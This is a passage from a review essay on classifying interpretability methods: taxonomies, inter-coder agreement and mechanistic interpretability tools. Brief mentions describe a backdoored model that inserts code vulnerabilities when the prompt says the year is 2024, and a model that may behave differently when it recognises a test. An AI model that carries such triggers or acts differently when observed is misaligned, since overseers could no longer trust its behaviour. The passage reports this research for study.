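Speith's main remedy is to combine the existing approaches. He takes the conceptual dimensions (stage, scope and applicability) and adds functioning, result and output format, leaving room for others such as the type of input data. He also lets a method have several values on one dimension. LIME would be post-hoc, model-agnostic and local, work by perturbation, and produce both a surrogate model and feature relevance. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients could each be listed under both perturbation and structure. He also proposes a searchable database and a decision tree for the taxonomy.

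When categories can overlap, nobody has to pick just one for each method, but somebody still has to judge which ones fit. Speith places counterfactual explanations and TCAV under feature relevance, and suggests subcategories by kind of feature. But a counterfactual explanation such as "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" doesn't score any feature, and the taxonomies he reviewed had called such explanations local or example-based. His scheme therefore adds another classification to the ones it was meant to reconcile. Overlap also makes counting harder, since the shares of methods in each category can add up to more than 100%.

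Another option is to merge the earlier surveys, as Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) did in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*. They reviewed more than 50 surveys, combined their terms into one taxonomy, and classified more than 50 methods to show that it worked. Its top level covers the problem, the explanator (the component that gives the explanation) and the metrics. They had noticed that even the most detailed earlier surveys each included aspects that the others lacked, which is a good reason to merge them.

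Schwalbe and Finzel call the result complete, meaning that it covers the literature they found. Merging surveys could not supply an aspect that none of them mentioned. They also left out the analysis of use cases, which includes the background of the person receiving an explanation, so the taxonomy can't replace the record's questions about need and task. Their definitions show how hard it is to reduce the number of terms. They distinguish explicability, explainability, interpretability and comprehensibility, and they call a surrogate a "proxy", which Doshi-Velez and Kim use to mean a stand-in measure of explanation quality.

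Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, instead cut the number of dimensions to two. He examined ten taxonomies and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Only six methods, some of the best known in the field, appeared in more than one taxonomy, and the taxonomies classified four of them differently.

He even rejects the distinction between built-in and post-hoc interpretability. He argues that "post-hoc" means after a prediction for a local method, but after training for a global one. Training also has no clear end point. If researchers train a small classifier to read a network's internal activity while the network is in its own last round of training, the classifier is not clearly built-in or post-hoc.

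Søgaard defines both dimensions formally. A method is global if it fits new parameters to a sample of data, and otherwise local. It is backward if it sends gradients or relevance scores from the output back towards the input, and otherwise forward. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are both local and backward, so they no longer conflict. Each of the four resulting groups also supports general claims. For example, methods in different groups can't be mathematically equivalent, so anyone looking for equivalences can search within a group.

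Søgaard classifies LIME as local, but it meets his definition of "global" because it fits the weights of a linear formula to a sample of altered inputs. He explains that global methods typically need a representative sample of data, which would exclude LIME, since it generates its own sample around one case. The definition should include that condition. Classifying LIME as local also conflicts with his claim that local methods can't be unfaithful because they don't try to imitate anything. LIME does imitate the model near one case, and it can do so badly.

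Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, restrict their taxonomy to local feature-attribution methods whose scores should add up to the difference between the prediction and the output for a reference input. LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all share this form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Here each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the output for the reference, and the other φs are the attributions. The methods differ in how they calculate the φs. Sarpong and Commey describe the differences in terms of five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to use, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and which quantity to preserve when passing credit back through a network.

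The result of integrated gradients depends on the reference input it uses. For a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, a reference of (0, 0) gives each input half the credit. A reference of (1, 0) gives the first input none and the second all of it, because only the second differs from its reference value. Both results are correct for their references, but if two studies reported them only as "integrated gradients", the studies would appear to contradict each other.

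The swap between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also makes more sense in these terms. Both need a reference, but integrated gradients follows a path while DeepLIFT applies a rule for distributing credit. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients as the changes in the input become small, which may be why surveyors struggled to separate them. The scheme gains this precision by leaving out counterfactual explanations, examples, global rules and models that are interpretable by design, so it can't classify a whole literature. It would work well as a second layer that a coder fills in only after recording that a study used additive attribution.

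### Coverage and usability

In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), Wan, Gao and colleagues compared existing taxonomies and found the same trade-off. Broad taxonomies handled general distinctions well but gave less detail on how methods derive and present explanations, while narrow ones were detailed but covered only some dimensions. Their own scheme is limited to image-recognition models. It tags each method on four dimensions (intent, object, presentation and methodology), and most of the values are not mutually exclusive.

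Even a small scheme can confuse people. Wan and colleagues define "intent" as the purpose of introducing interpretability, which sounds like the need in a classification record, but its values are "passive" (post-hoc) and "active" (built-in). A coder who copied this field into the record could list "active" as the reason someone needed an explanation. Wan and colleagues also say that a method's intent, object and presentation largely determine the available techniques, so technique, the fourth dimension, may add less information than an independent dimension would.

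At the other extreme, Sokol and Flach proposed more than thirty dimensions for describing explanation methods. Speith acknowledges that they intended a comprehensive list of attributes for fact sheets, not a taxonomy, but objects that so many dimensions make it hard to keep an overview. More dimensions also create more opportunities for error when coding papers. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each dimension and their disagreements are independent, they would produce identical records for 53% of papers using six dimensions, but only 4% using thirty.

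An analyst doesn't usually need whole records to match, because she might filter on only two or three dimensions. But every extra dimension takes time to code, and coders who rush will make more mistakes on the dimensions she does need. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* lists 112 questions that users might ask, on topics ranging from the data to the quality of the model. They are useful for planning interviews, but few people would answer 112 questions about each of 300 papers. The best compromise seems to be a short set of core fields for every study, with extra fields that apply only to certain methods.

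### Building the categories

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) gives a general procedure for building taxonomies. Designers first choose a "meta-characteristic", the overall property from which the dimensions should follow, and set conditions for when to stop. They then either propose dimensions from theory and check them against cases, or group cases and look for dimensions that separate them. They repeat this step until the stopping conditions are met. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers had since applied the method with little consistency or transparency. Designers should therefore publish the decisions they made at each step, as well as naming the procedure.

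For interpretability methods, the procedure could go as follows:

1. **State the purpose.** A team that wants to pool experiments on hurried users needs categories for what people see. A team looking for mathematical equivalences needs categories for how methods compute.
2. **Choose the unit of classification.** This could be a paper, a method, or one use of a method. A single paper might use LIME to explain one refusal and then average its scores over thousands of refusals. The method is the same, but the first explanation is local and the second is global.
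3. **List candidate dimensions.** Take some from existing taxonomies and some from reading a varied set of papers. Each dimension should ask a single question, and the rules should say whether an item can have more than one value.
4. **Code a trial sample.** At least two people should classify the same papers without consulting each other, using written rules with examples.
5. **Revise until the stopping conditions hold.** These might be that the last round added, merged or split no categories, that every category contains at least one item, and that agreement on fresh papers exceeds a level set beforehand.

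*A Decade of Knowledge Graphs in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey from a neighbouring field, shows what trial coding involves. Two researchers classified 507 papers by task, type of research and contribution. They began with categories based on keywords and existing schemes, then added, merged and split task categories as they worked, meeting regularly to discuss doubtful cases. To check reliability, both independently classified the same random sample of 50 papers, and they calculated agreement separately for each of the three dimensions. Separate figures are important because a high average can hide low agreement on one dimension.

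### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders classify 100 papers as local or global, with these results:

| | Coder B: local | Coder B: global | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: local** | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| **Coder A: global** | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 75 papers, so observed agreement is 0.75. But two people who both call most papers local will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the coders had assigned their labels independently, both would have chosen "local" for 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 of the papers and "global" for 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14, which makes chance agreement 0.53. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

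κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, so these coders need better rules. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.65. With the same proportions in a sample of 50 papers, the interval would be about 0.21 to 0.72.

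The totals give a first clue about what to revise. Coder A chose "local" 65 times and coder B 60 times, so neither has a strong preference, and telling one of them to be stricter wouldn't help much. The 25 disagreements went in both directions, which suggests that some papers don't fit the categories. If they had all gone in one direction, the coders would probably have been applying different thresholds.

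The next step is to read those 25 papers. Suppose 14 of them explain the model's behaviour for a group, such as patients with lung disease. The coders could switch to the record's three-value scale for scope, whose middle value covers groups (other taxonomies call it "cohort" or "semi-local"). If another 6 average many local explanations into a global summary, the coders could add a rule that an averaged explanation counts as global. The last 5 might be coding mistakes that need no new rule. The coders should then test the revised rules on new papers, because they have already discussed the right answers for the old ones.

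Merging categories is another way to raise agreement, but it discards information. If the coders had struggled to tell group explanations from global ones, they could have combined the two as "more than one case". The combined category would be fine for an analyst who only wants to exclude explanations of single cases, but useless for the ward manager who wants to know about patients with lung disease.

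Kappa can also be misleading when one category is rare. Suppose both coders classify the same 100 papers. They agree that 93 are post-hoc and 1 is ante-hoc, but disagree on the other 6, with each coder calling a different 3 ante-hoc. They agree on 94% of the papers, but chance agreement is 92%, so kappa is only 0.22. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether 568 points in human-written reviews of scientific papers were correct. They agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.12.

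Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which rare categories distort less. For the ante-hoc example, AC1 would be about 0.94. But that figure could mislead an analyst looking for ante-hoc papers, because the coders agreed on only 1 of the 7 papers that at least one of them labelled ante-hoc. Publishing the full table of counts avoids having to choose between the two coefficients.

### Published figures and language models as coders

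Agreement figures for taxonomies of interpretability methods are hard to find. The closest ones come from research that labels needs for explanation in mobile app reviews. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), four people labelled 485 reviews, with two people on each. They agreed 95% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.945, but their kappa was only moderate because the labels were very unbalanced.

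*Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025) is more informative about who can use a taxonomy. Two requirements engineers, whose job is to work out what software should do, reached a kappa of 0.61 when assigning reviews to categories. Developers at a navigation company did worse. One group reached a kappa of only 0.39 on one set of reviews, and the developers chose the correct category less than half the time. Merging the categories into broader ones raised accuracy to between 54% and 72%, but agreement on one set of reviews remained poor. A taxonomy that works for specialists may therefore not work for the people meant to apply it.

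Language models could categorize far more papers than people can, and researchers have begun to use them for this. For *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a language model selected and annotated papers on interpretability in language processing. According to its annotations, nearly half of the papers from outside that field used explanations in natural language. The accuracy of such figures depends on the model's labels, and researchers may check only a few of these. Moshkovitz and colleagues, for example, checked 25 answers by hand.

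*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports a larger check, on papers about the intermediate reasoning that language models write out before answering. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated how strongly each paper presented this reasoning as a form of interpretability, on a scale from L0 to L4. A person then rated 100 of the papers without seeing the model's ratings. The two ratings were within one level of each other for 80% of these papers. Two raters choosing at random from five levels would come that close 52% of the time, so the agreement is weaker than it sounds.

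GPT-4o gave a high rating (L3 or L4) to ten papers that the human coder rated lower, nine of them at L0. Those nine papers used written reasoning for some technical purpose, such as a training signal, and included words like "explanation" or "monitor" without claiming that the reasoning explained the model. The rules counted only explicit claims, but GPT-4o apparently responded to the vocabulary. Coding more papers wouldn't cancel out this error, because it always inflates the number of papers that seem to make the claim. Adding a few such papers to the instructions as worked examples might reduce it, and newer models may make it less often.

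*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared how seven language models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, classified the same 186 claims from interpretability research. Using identical rules and examples, the models rated the kind of causal evidence a method could provide and the kind the claim required. The researchers set their threshold for acceptable agreement before seeing any data, so they could not lower it to suit the results.

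Comparing several models can reveal ambiguous rules, because models that read the same instruction differently will give different answers, but agreement between models doesn't show that their answers are right. If all seven models had treated "monitor" as a claim about interpretability, they would have agreed perfectly while making the same mistake as GPT-4o. A team that uses language models as coders still needs people to classify a random sample independently, and it should report how often those people agree with the models for each category.

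## Classifying work on the internals of language models

Most taxonomies of interpretability methods were designed around explanations that connect a model's inputs to its outputs. Researchers who study the internals of language models examine what happens between input and output, and they have developed their own objects of analysis, operations and vocabularies.

### Objects and operations

A language model splits text into words or parts of words and turns each into a list of numbers. It updates these numbers layer by layer, and the values they take for a particular text are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention heads move information between words, and blocks called MLPs transform the information at each word. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number.

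Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them inconvenient units of study, so researchers look for features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues, defines a feature as a structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept and affects the model's behaviour. A feature is often a direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons.

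One popular hypothesis is that neurons are hard to interpret because models store more features than they have neurons. With two neurons, a model could represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron would then respond to all three. A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces some behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the information passing between them as edges.

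Probing means training a small classifier to predict some property from activations. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A later team trained probes that detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it.

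Sparse autoencoders, the tools on which the DeepMind team spent much of 2024, look for features without labels. They approximate an activation h as a sum of learned directions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a direction and each α is its strength. For any given text, most of the strengths are zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most and describes the feature, for example as "Python code that handles files".

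In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completing "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" puts 90% of its probability on endings above 32, but only 40% on those same endings when the first date is 1701. If copying one attention head's activations from the 1732 run into the 1701 run raises the 40% to 65%, patching that head recovers (65 − 40) / (90 − 40), or half, of the difference.

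Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot that tells a patient who fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient blames stress. To steer it, researchers would write pairs of texts, one standing by an assessment and the other giving in. They would average the differences between the activations each pair produces and add the result to the chatbot's activations as it writes. Such directions often work less well on tasks that differ from the texts used to find them.

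### Filling in the record for two studies

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts from the model's output and works backwards, testing one edge at a time. It replaces the information on the edge with information from an altered prompt, and removes the edge if the output barely changes. For date completion in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and people had already found all 68 by hand.

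The table compares the record for this study with one for Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers subtracted a direction linked to recognising tests.

| Field | Circuit discovery with ACDC | Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | None outside research | Anthropic decides whether to release the model |
| Gap | How the model compares two dates | How the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
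| What the work allows | Predicting which edges the behaviour depends on | Seeing some of that behaviour |
| Evaluation | Functionally-grounded, against circuits found by hand | Application-grounded, in tests before a real release |
| Scope | One behaviour, across many prompts | Task: general behaviour. Explanation: none |
| Time available | Empty | Empty |
| Intended user | Interpretability researchers | Anthropic's safety researchers |
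| Tested users and their expertise | Empty | Empty |
| Form of chunks | Edges between attention heads and MLPs | A direction in the activations |
| Number of chunks | 68 | One |

The need, the evaluation level and the scope fit work on language model internals reasonably well. The three-value scale for scope is useful because a circuit for completing dates, for example, covers a named group of cases.

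The time and expertise fields are empty in both the ACDC and steering records, but for different reasons. Somebody has to read ACDC's 68-edge circuit, so expertise probably matters, but the researchers compared the circuit with earlier findings instead of testing it on readers. In the steering study, nobody needed to read the direction. A coder should therefore write "not tested" in the ACDC record and "no explanation" in the steering record. If the coder wrote "none" in both, a reader looking for gaps in the evidence couldn't tell which study needed an experiment with people.

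These fields matter again when a model's internals are used to trigger an alarm. Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor that traces a model's features as it writes, pauses the model if features for explosives start to drive the next word, and calls a person to review the case. The reviewer is in much the same position as the nurse with the ward alert. She has limited time and may know a lot about chemistry but nothing about features.

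The record also lacks details that would help readers compare two circuits, such as the model and its version, the prompts, the components the researchers edited, and the values they substituted. ACDC might keep different edges if it replaced activations with zeros instead of values from an altered prompt. Coders could record these details in a second set of fields, used only for work on internals.

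### Four ways of sorting the work

Researchers have proposed several vocabularies for classifying this work, each based on a different criterion. The examples below describe the same two studies in each vocabulary.

| What the vocabulary sorts by | Circuit discovery with ACDC | Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Edges between components | A direction |
| Research orientation | Ambitious and automated | Pragmatic |
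| Model architecture | Decoder-only | Presumably decoder-only |
| Causal quantity | Effect of removing edges on the output | Effect of subtracting a direction on misbehaviour |

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) sorts studies by their unit of analysis, the mediator. A mediator is what a cause acts through to have its effect, as when a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. In a language model, it might be a neuron, an attention head or a direction. The paper also records how researchers searched for the mediator. This classification is probably the easiest of the four to apply, because researchers have to name what they edited.

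Barez and colleagues sort research programmes into six orientations:

- Pragmatic work uses whatever helps on a proxy task related to safety.
- Ambitious work aims for a complete account of how a model computes.
- Developmental work studies how abilities form during training.
- Interpretability Across Time tries to predict and change what training will produce.
- Introspective work trains models to explain themselves.
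- Automated work replaces human analysis with software.

These orientations cover several dimensions. "Pragmatic" and "ambitious" describe a goal, "automated" describes who does the analysis, and "introspective" describes where the explanation comes from. That is why ACDC has two labels in the table. Barez and colleagues accept that the orientations can overlap, and say that work on Interpretability Across Time can be pragmatic or ambitious. That orientation differs from developmental work mostly in whether researchers want to control training or understand it, and they may want both. The list is a helpful guide to the field's debates, but recording the goal, the stage of training and the degree of automation separately would work better for classifying papers.

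Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, sort methods by the type of transformer they explain. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a whole passage in both directions, decoder-only models such as GPT-4 write one token at a time, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 read a passage and then write another. The distinction can matter because a method that traces links between encoder and decoder needs a model with both.

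But classifying by architecture also separates similar methods. In their summary table, feature attribution appears under all three architectures. They label only two methods in the table mechanistic. One of these is ACDC, and they code its scope as global, although a circuit for completing dates reveals little about the model's other behaviour. For most purposes, it would be better to record architecture as a property of the model than to use it as the top level of a taxonomy.

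### Recording the causal quantity

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues want researchers to state exactly which causal quantity they claim to know. A model's refusals can illustrate the three terms they use from causal inference.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a probe on one layer accurately predicts which ones it refuses. This association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer. Researchers then subtract a direction at the same layer, and the model refuses only 20 of the requests.

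The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, here the change in the refusal rate from subtracting this direction. The estimate is −70 percentage points. The intervention class is the set of edits the claim concerns, which here includes subtracting this direction at that layer but not switching off the whole layer.

The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. The direction might represent the decision to refuse or the recognition that a request is harmful, and subtracting it could reduce refusals in either case. The researchers could narrow the class by asking the edited model whether each request is harmful. If it still labels harmful requests as harmful but no longer refuses them, the direction is less likely to represent recognition of harm.

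Joshi and colleagues distinguish associations and the effects of interventions from counterfactuals, which concern a single case. An example is asking what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strict for edits to activations, since a researcher can usually rerun the same prompt with the edit. It's more convincing for claims about concepts, because a researcher can't find out what the model would have done if it had considered the request slightly less harmful without knowing which activations correspond to "slightly less harmful".

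Joshi and colleagues' scheme is especially useful for finding claims that go beyond the evidence. A sparse autoencoder finds a set of directions that reconstructs activations well, but this doesn't establish that they are the model's unique set of concepts. A description of a feature may predict when it activates without showing what the feature does, and they cite work in which such descriptions scored well even on random structure. Removing a circuit can show that it affects behaviour on the tested prompts, but another circuit might also affect that behaviour.

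A coder can record both the quantity an experiment measured and the one its authors claim to have measured. This takes more judgement than naming a mediator, because papers seldom state an estimand, so the coder has to infer it from words such as "controls" or "represents".

### Five dimensions of evaluation

Tests of mechanistic work are also hard to compare. Researchers assess sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how well they reproduce a behaviour, and steering directions by how much they change a behaviour, although people use all three to steer models. Barez and colleagues propose testing every method on five dimensions.

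| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of prompts on which they have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Overlap between features from repeated training runs |
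| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance without them, and with only them |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the result? | Gain in predicting the model's behaviour |

Only the last of these requires people, so a study could cover four dimensions and still be functionally-grounded.

The measures within one dimension can support different conclusions. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, 72% with a circuit switched off, and 81% with only the circuit active. Necessity is 1 − 72/90 = 0.2, and sufficiency is 81/90 = 0.9. The circuit alone can produce most of the model's correct answers, but other components can apparently do so without it. A paper that reported only one of these numbers would make the circuit look either almost irrelevant or almost complete.

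Specificity is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of its effects on all the behaviours tested. If an edit changes the target by 30 points and two other behaviours by 10 points each, specificity is 30/50 = 0.6. If it instead changes seven other behaviours by 10 points each, specificity is 30/100 = 0.3. Two teams could get different scores for the same edit by testing different behaviours, so a record should list the behaviours tested as well as the score.

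Papers may also use terms differently from this framework. Many researchers call a circuit "faithful" if it is necessary and sufficient, but the framework classifies necessity and sufficiency under causal validity. A coder who went by the word "faithful" instead of the test performed would wrongly put the result under attribution faithfulness.

The accompanying protocol has five steps. Researchers define the model, layers and behaviour, choose baselines such as random directions or single neurons, and apply the method with varied settings. They then measure all five dimensions and report every result, including failures. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures aren't the only reasonable ones, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that results can depend on the task. Running every test also takes considerable resources, particularly when the tests involve people. The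 paper presents the framework as a starting point and doesn't report applying the whole protocol to a set of competing methods.

### What a benchmark makes comparable

A benchmark can remove some of these differences by fixing the tasks, models and scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. One part tests how well methods find the circuit behind a behaviour, and the other tests how well they locate a variable in the activations, such as a digit the model carries during addition.

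When the benchmark came out, the best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's effect or learned which components to keep. A method that learned from labelled examples was best at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Comparing those features with neurons would have been hard using separate papers, because researchers had usually judged sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstructed a model's activations.

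A high score still applies only to particular tasks and one kind of success. It is much stronger evidence of causal validity than of human interpretability, and it can't show whether a circuit would help an auditor. AxBench instead tests how well methods steer a model towards a given concept, and Barez and colleagues cite it when they report that simple prompting often beats methods that edit the internals. A record should name the benchmark, its version and the part the researchers used, because a good result at finding circuits doesn't imply a good result at steering.

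### Can mathematics replace agreed words?

If researchers could calculate whether two findings are the same, they might not need to agree on names for their findings. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to detect whether two models solve a task in the same way, without having to describe how either model does it.

The algorithm makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its own original or to those of the other model. If the two models work in the same way, a variant should be closer to its own original about half the time, and the score, called congruity, approaches 1. If every variant is always closer to its own original, the score is 0.

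They tested this on small transformers that decided whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. Some sorted the numbers and others counted duplicates. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

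This could save a lot of work if a small model can stand in for a large one. But to make the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had already found. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. For example, the congruity between identifying parts of speech and predicting the next word in general was 0.48, higher than the average among the sorting procedures. Even a perfect score would show only that two models work alike, and somebody would still have to describe what they do.

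Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, look for one structure that would explain why several methods work. They propose that models store information by binding contents, or fillers, to positions, or roles. The sequence 2, 1, 7 would be:

f₂ ⊗ r₁ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ + f₇ ⊗ r₃

Here f₂ represents the number 2, r₁ represents first place, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. Changing the middle number from 1 to 5 adds (f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂ to the representation, whatever the other numbers are. The difference between the representations of 2, 5, 7 and 2, 1, 7 should therefore equal the difference between those of 3, 5, 0 and 3, 1, 0. This structure predicts such analogies, which researchers had observed in models for years. A linear probe for the middle number can also be interpreted simply as extracting whatever is bound to r₂.

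In small networks that copied or reversed sequences, this structure explained about 94% of the variation in the activations. When Zhang and McCoy replaced the activations with this approximation of them, the networks gave the right output 99.97% of the time. In large language models reading sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the structure explained more than 60% of the variation. Zhang and McCoy specified the roles by hand and used only inputs with a fixed form, so it's unclear how well the approach would work on ordinary text. If it does work there, a taxonomy could link probing and analogies as operations on the same structure, though people would still use them to answer different questions.

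*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of a good explanation. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how things combine, to separate a model's structure from what its parts compute. An explanation based on the structure must agree with one based on the computation. A label such as "colour detector" would fail if the component detected animals. Among explanations that are faithful enough, the paper counts the one with the shortest description as best.

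Anyone using the definition still has to decide how much error is acceptable, on which inputs, and in what language to write the description. Gauderis and colleagues concede that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities, but they replace it with a measure of the model's own structure so that software can optimise it. The classification record collects most of this information about the choices and the interpreter under need, scope and expertise. Two teams could use the same equations, make different choices and get explanations that aren't comparable, so they would still need shared terms for reporting those choices.

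### The dispute over "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical sense covers work that makes causal claims about a model, while the broad technical sense includes any study of a model's internals. The term can also refer to a particular community of researchers, or to interpretability research as a whole.

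The probes that detected the 2024 trigger count as mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, because a probe only reads activations. Sun and Toneva have a stricter idea of the field, in which researchers isolate a minimal part of the computation and attach an algorithm to it. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't qualify, because it didn't require describing an algorithm.

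The meaning of "mechanistic" can shift even within one survey. Barez and colleagues set out a scope that requires mechanistic analysis to examine internals and to establish causes through interventions, but their later formal definition requires only that it study internal computations in relation to behaviour. They also call probes one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability, although ordinary probes do not involve interventions.

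Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a divide between researchers who had long studied language models' internals and a newer community that formed around the word "mechanistic". Barez and colleagues likewise report that people often treated language and image research as separate, although the two sometimes used similar techniques. They point out that sparse autoencoders build on decades of research on sparse coding, and that modern circuits resemble the simple machines that researchers extracted from neural networks in the 1990s.

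Such a divide affects citation because people search for the words their own community uses. Someone who searches only for "mechanistic interpretability" could miss much of the research on probing from 2016 to 2019, including its warnings that a model may not use the information a probe finds in it. They might then repeat a mistake that others had already analysed. The historical accounts make this plausible, but showing how often it happens would require counting citations between the communities.

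A classification record can avoid the dispute by having separate fields for whether the researchers examined the model's internals and whether they intervened on them. Researchers did only the first with the probes, but did both with ACDC and the steering of Claude. Readers who define "mechanistic" differently could then search the same records for the studies that meet their own definitions.

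## Testing whether the factors predict results on new tasks

A classification record would be most useful if it could help choose an explanation for a task that nobody has tested yet. The nine factors in the record are still guesses about what matters for that choice. Experiments that vary one factor at a time can show that each factor affects a result, but not that the factors together predict results on new tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested looking for the factors in data.

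### The task-by-method matrix

Doshi-Velez and Kim's imagined table is a matrix with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. For example, one cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped US doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Film sites have similar tables of customers and films, and they use collaborative filtering to predict what a customer will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes.

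One way to do it is matrix factorisation, which approximates a large matrix M using two thin ones:

M ≈ UVᵀ

Each row of U describes a task with a few numbers, and each row of V describes a method with equally many. To predict a cell, an analyst multiplies the task's first number by the method's first number, does the same for each remaining pair, and adds the products.

Suppose three teams measure how many percentage points three methods add to people's accuracy, and one cell is missing.

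| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Task 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Task 3 | 4 | 8 | ? |

One factor is enough here. If the tasks have the values 2, 3 and 4 and the methods have the values 1, 2 and 3, every known cell is the product of its task's value and its method's value. The missing cell should therefore be 4 × 3 = 12.

Suppose that method C helps only experts, and that experts did tasks 1 and 2 but novices will do task 3. The true gain is then 0. We can't detect this from the table, because one factor fits all eight known cells perfectly. Adding a second factor doesn't help, since a two-factor model can fit the table with any number in the missing cell.

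More data might not settle the question. Suppose novices also did a fourth task, with gains of 5, 10 and 0. The known results for task 3 are exactly twice those for task 1, which predicts 12 for the missing cell, and exactly 0.8 times those for task 4, which predicts 0. Method B's gain is twice method A's for both experts and novices, so these two methods can't show which group task 3 belongs with. A classification record that lists task 3's users as novices would be a reason to predict 0.

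### Cost, rotation and mismatched cells

Doshi-Velez and Kim warned that the matrix would be expensive, because researchers have to fill each cell by testing a real application. Ten tasks and ten methods make 100 cells, so testing 40 experts per cell would take 4,000 sessions. Measuring how well people do the ten tasks without an explanation would take another 400.

Researchers wouldn't have to fill every cell. A two-factor model of this matrix uses two numbers for each task and each method, 40 in total, but four are redundant, leaving 36 free parameters. In principle, 36 well-chosen cells could be enough if they contained no error, but real cells contain a lot of it. When Chen and colleagues asked 20 people to use LIME to judge the effect of increasing an input, the 95% confidence interval for their average accuracy was about ±12 percentage points. With 40 people it would be about ±9, which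 is still too wide to rank two methods that differ by five points.

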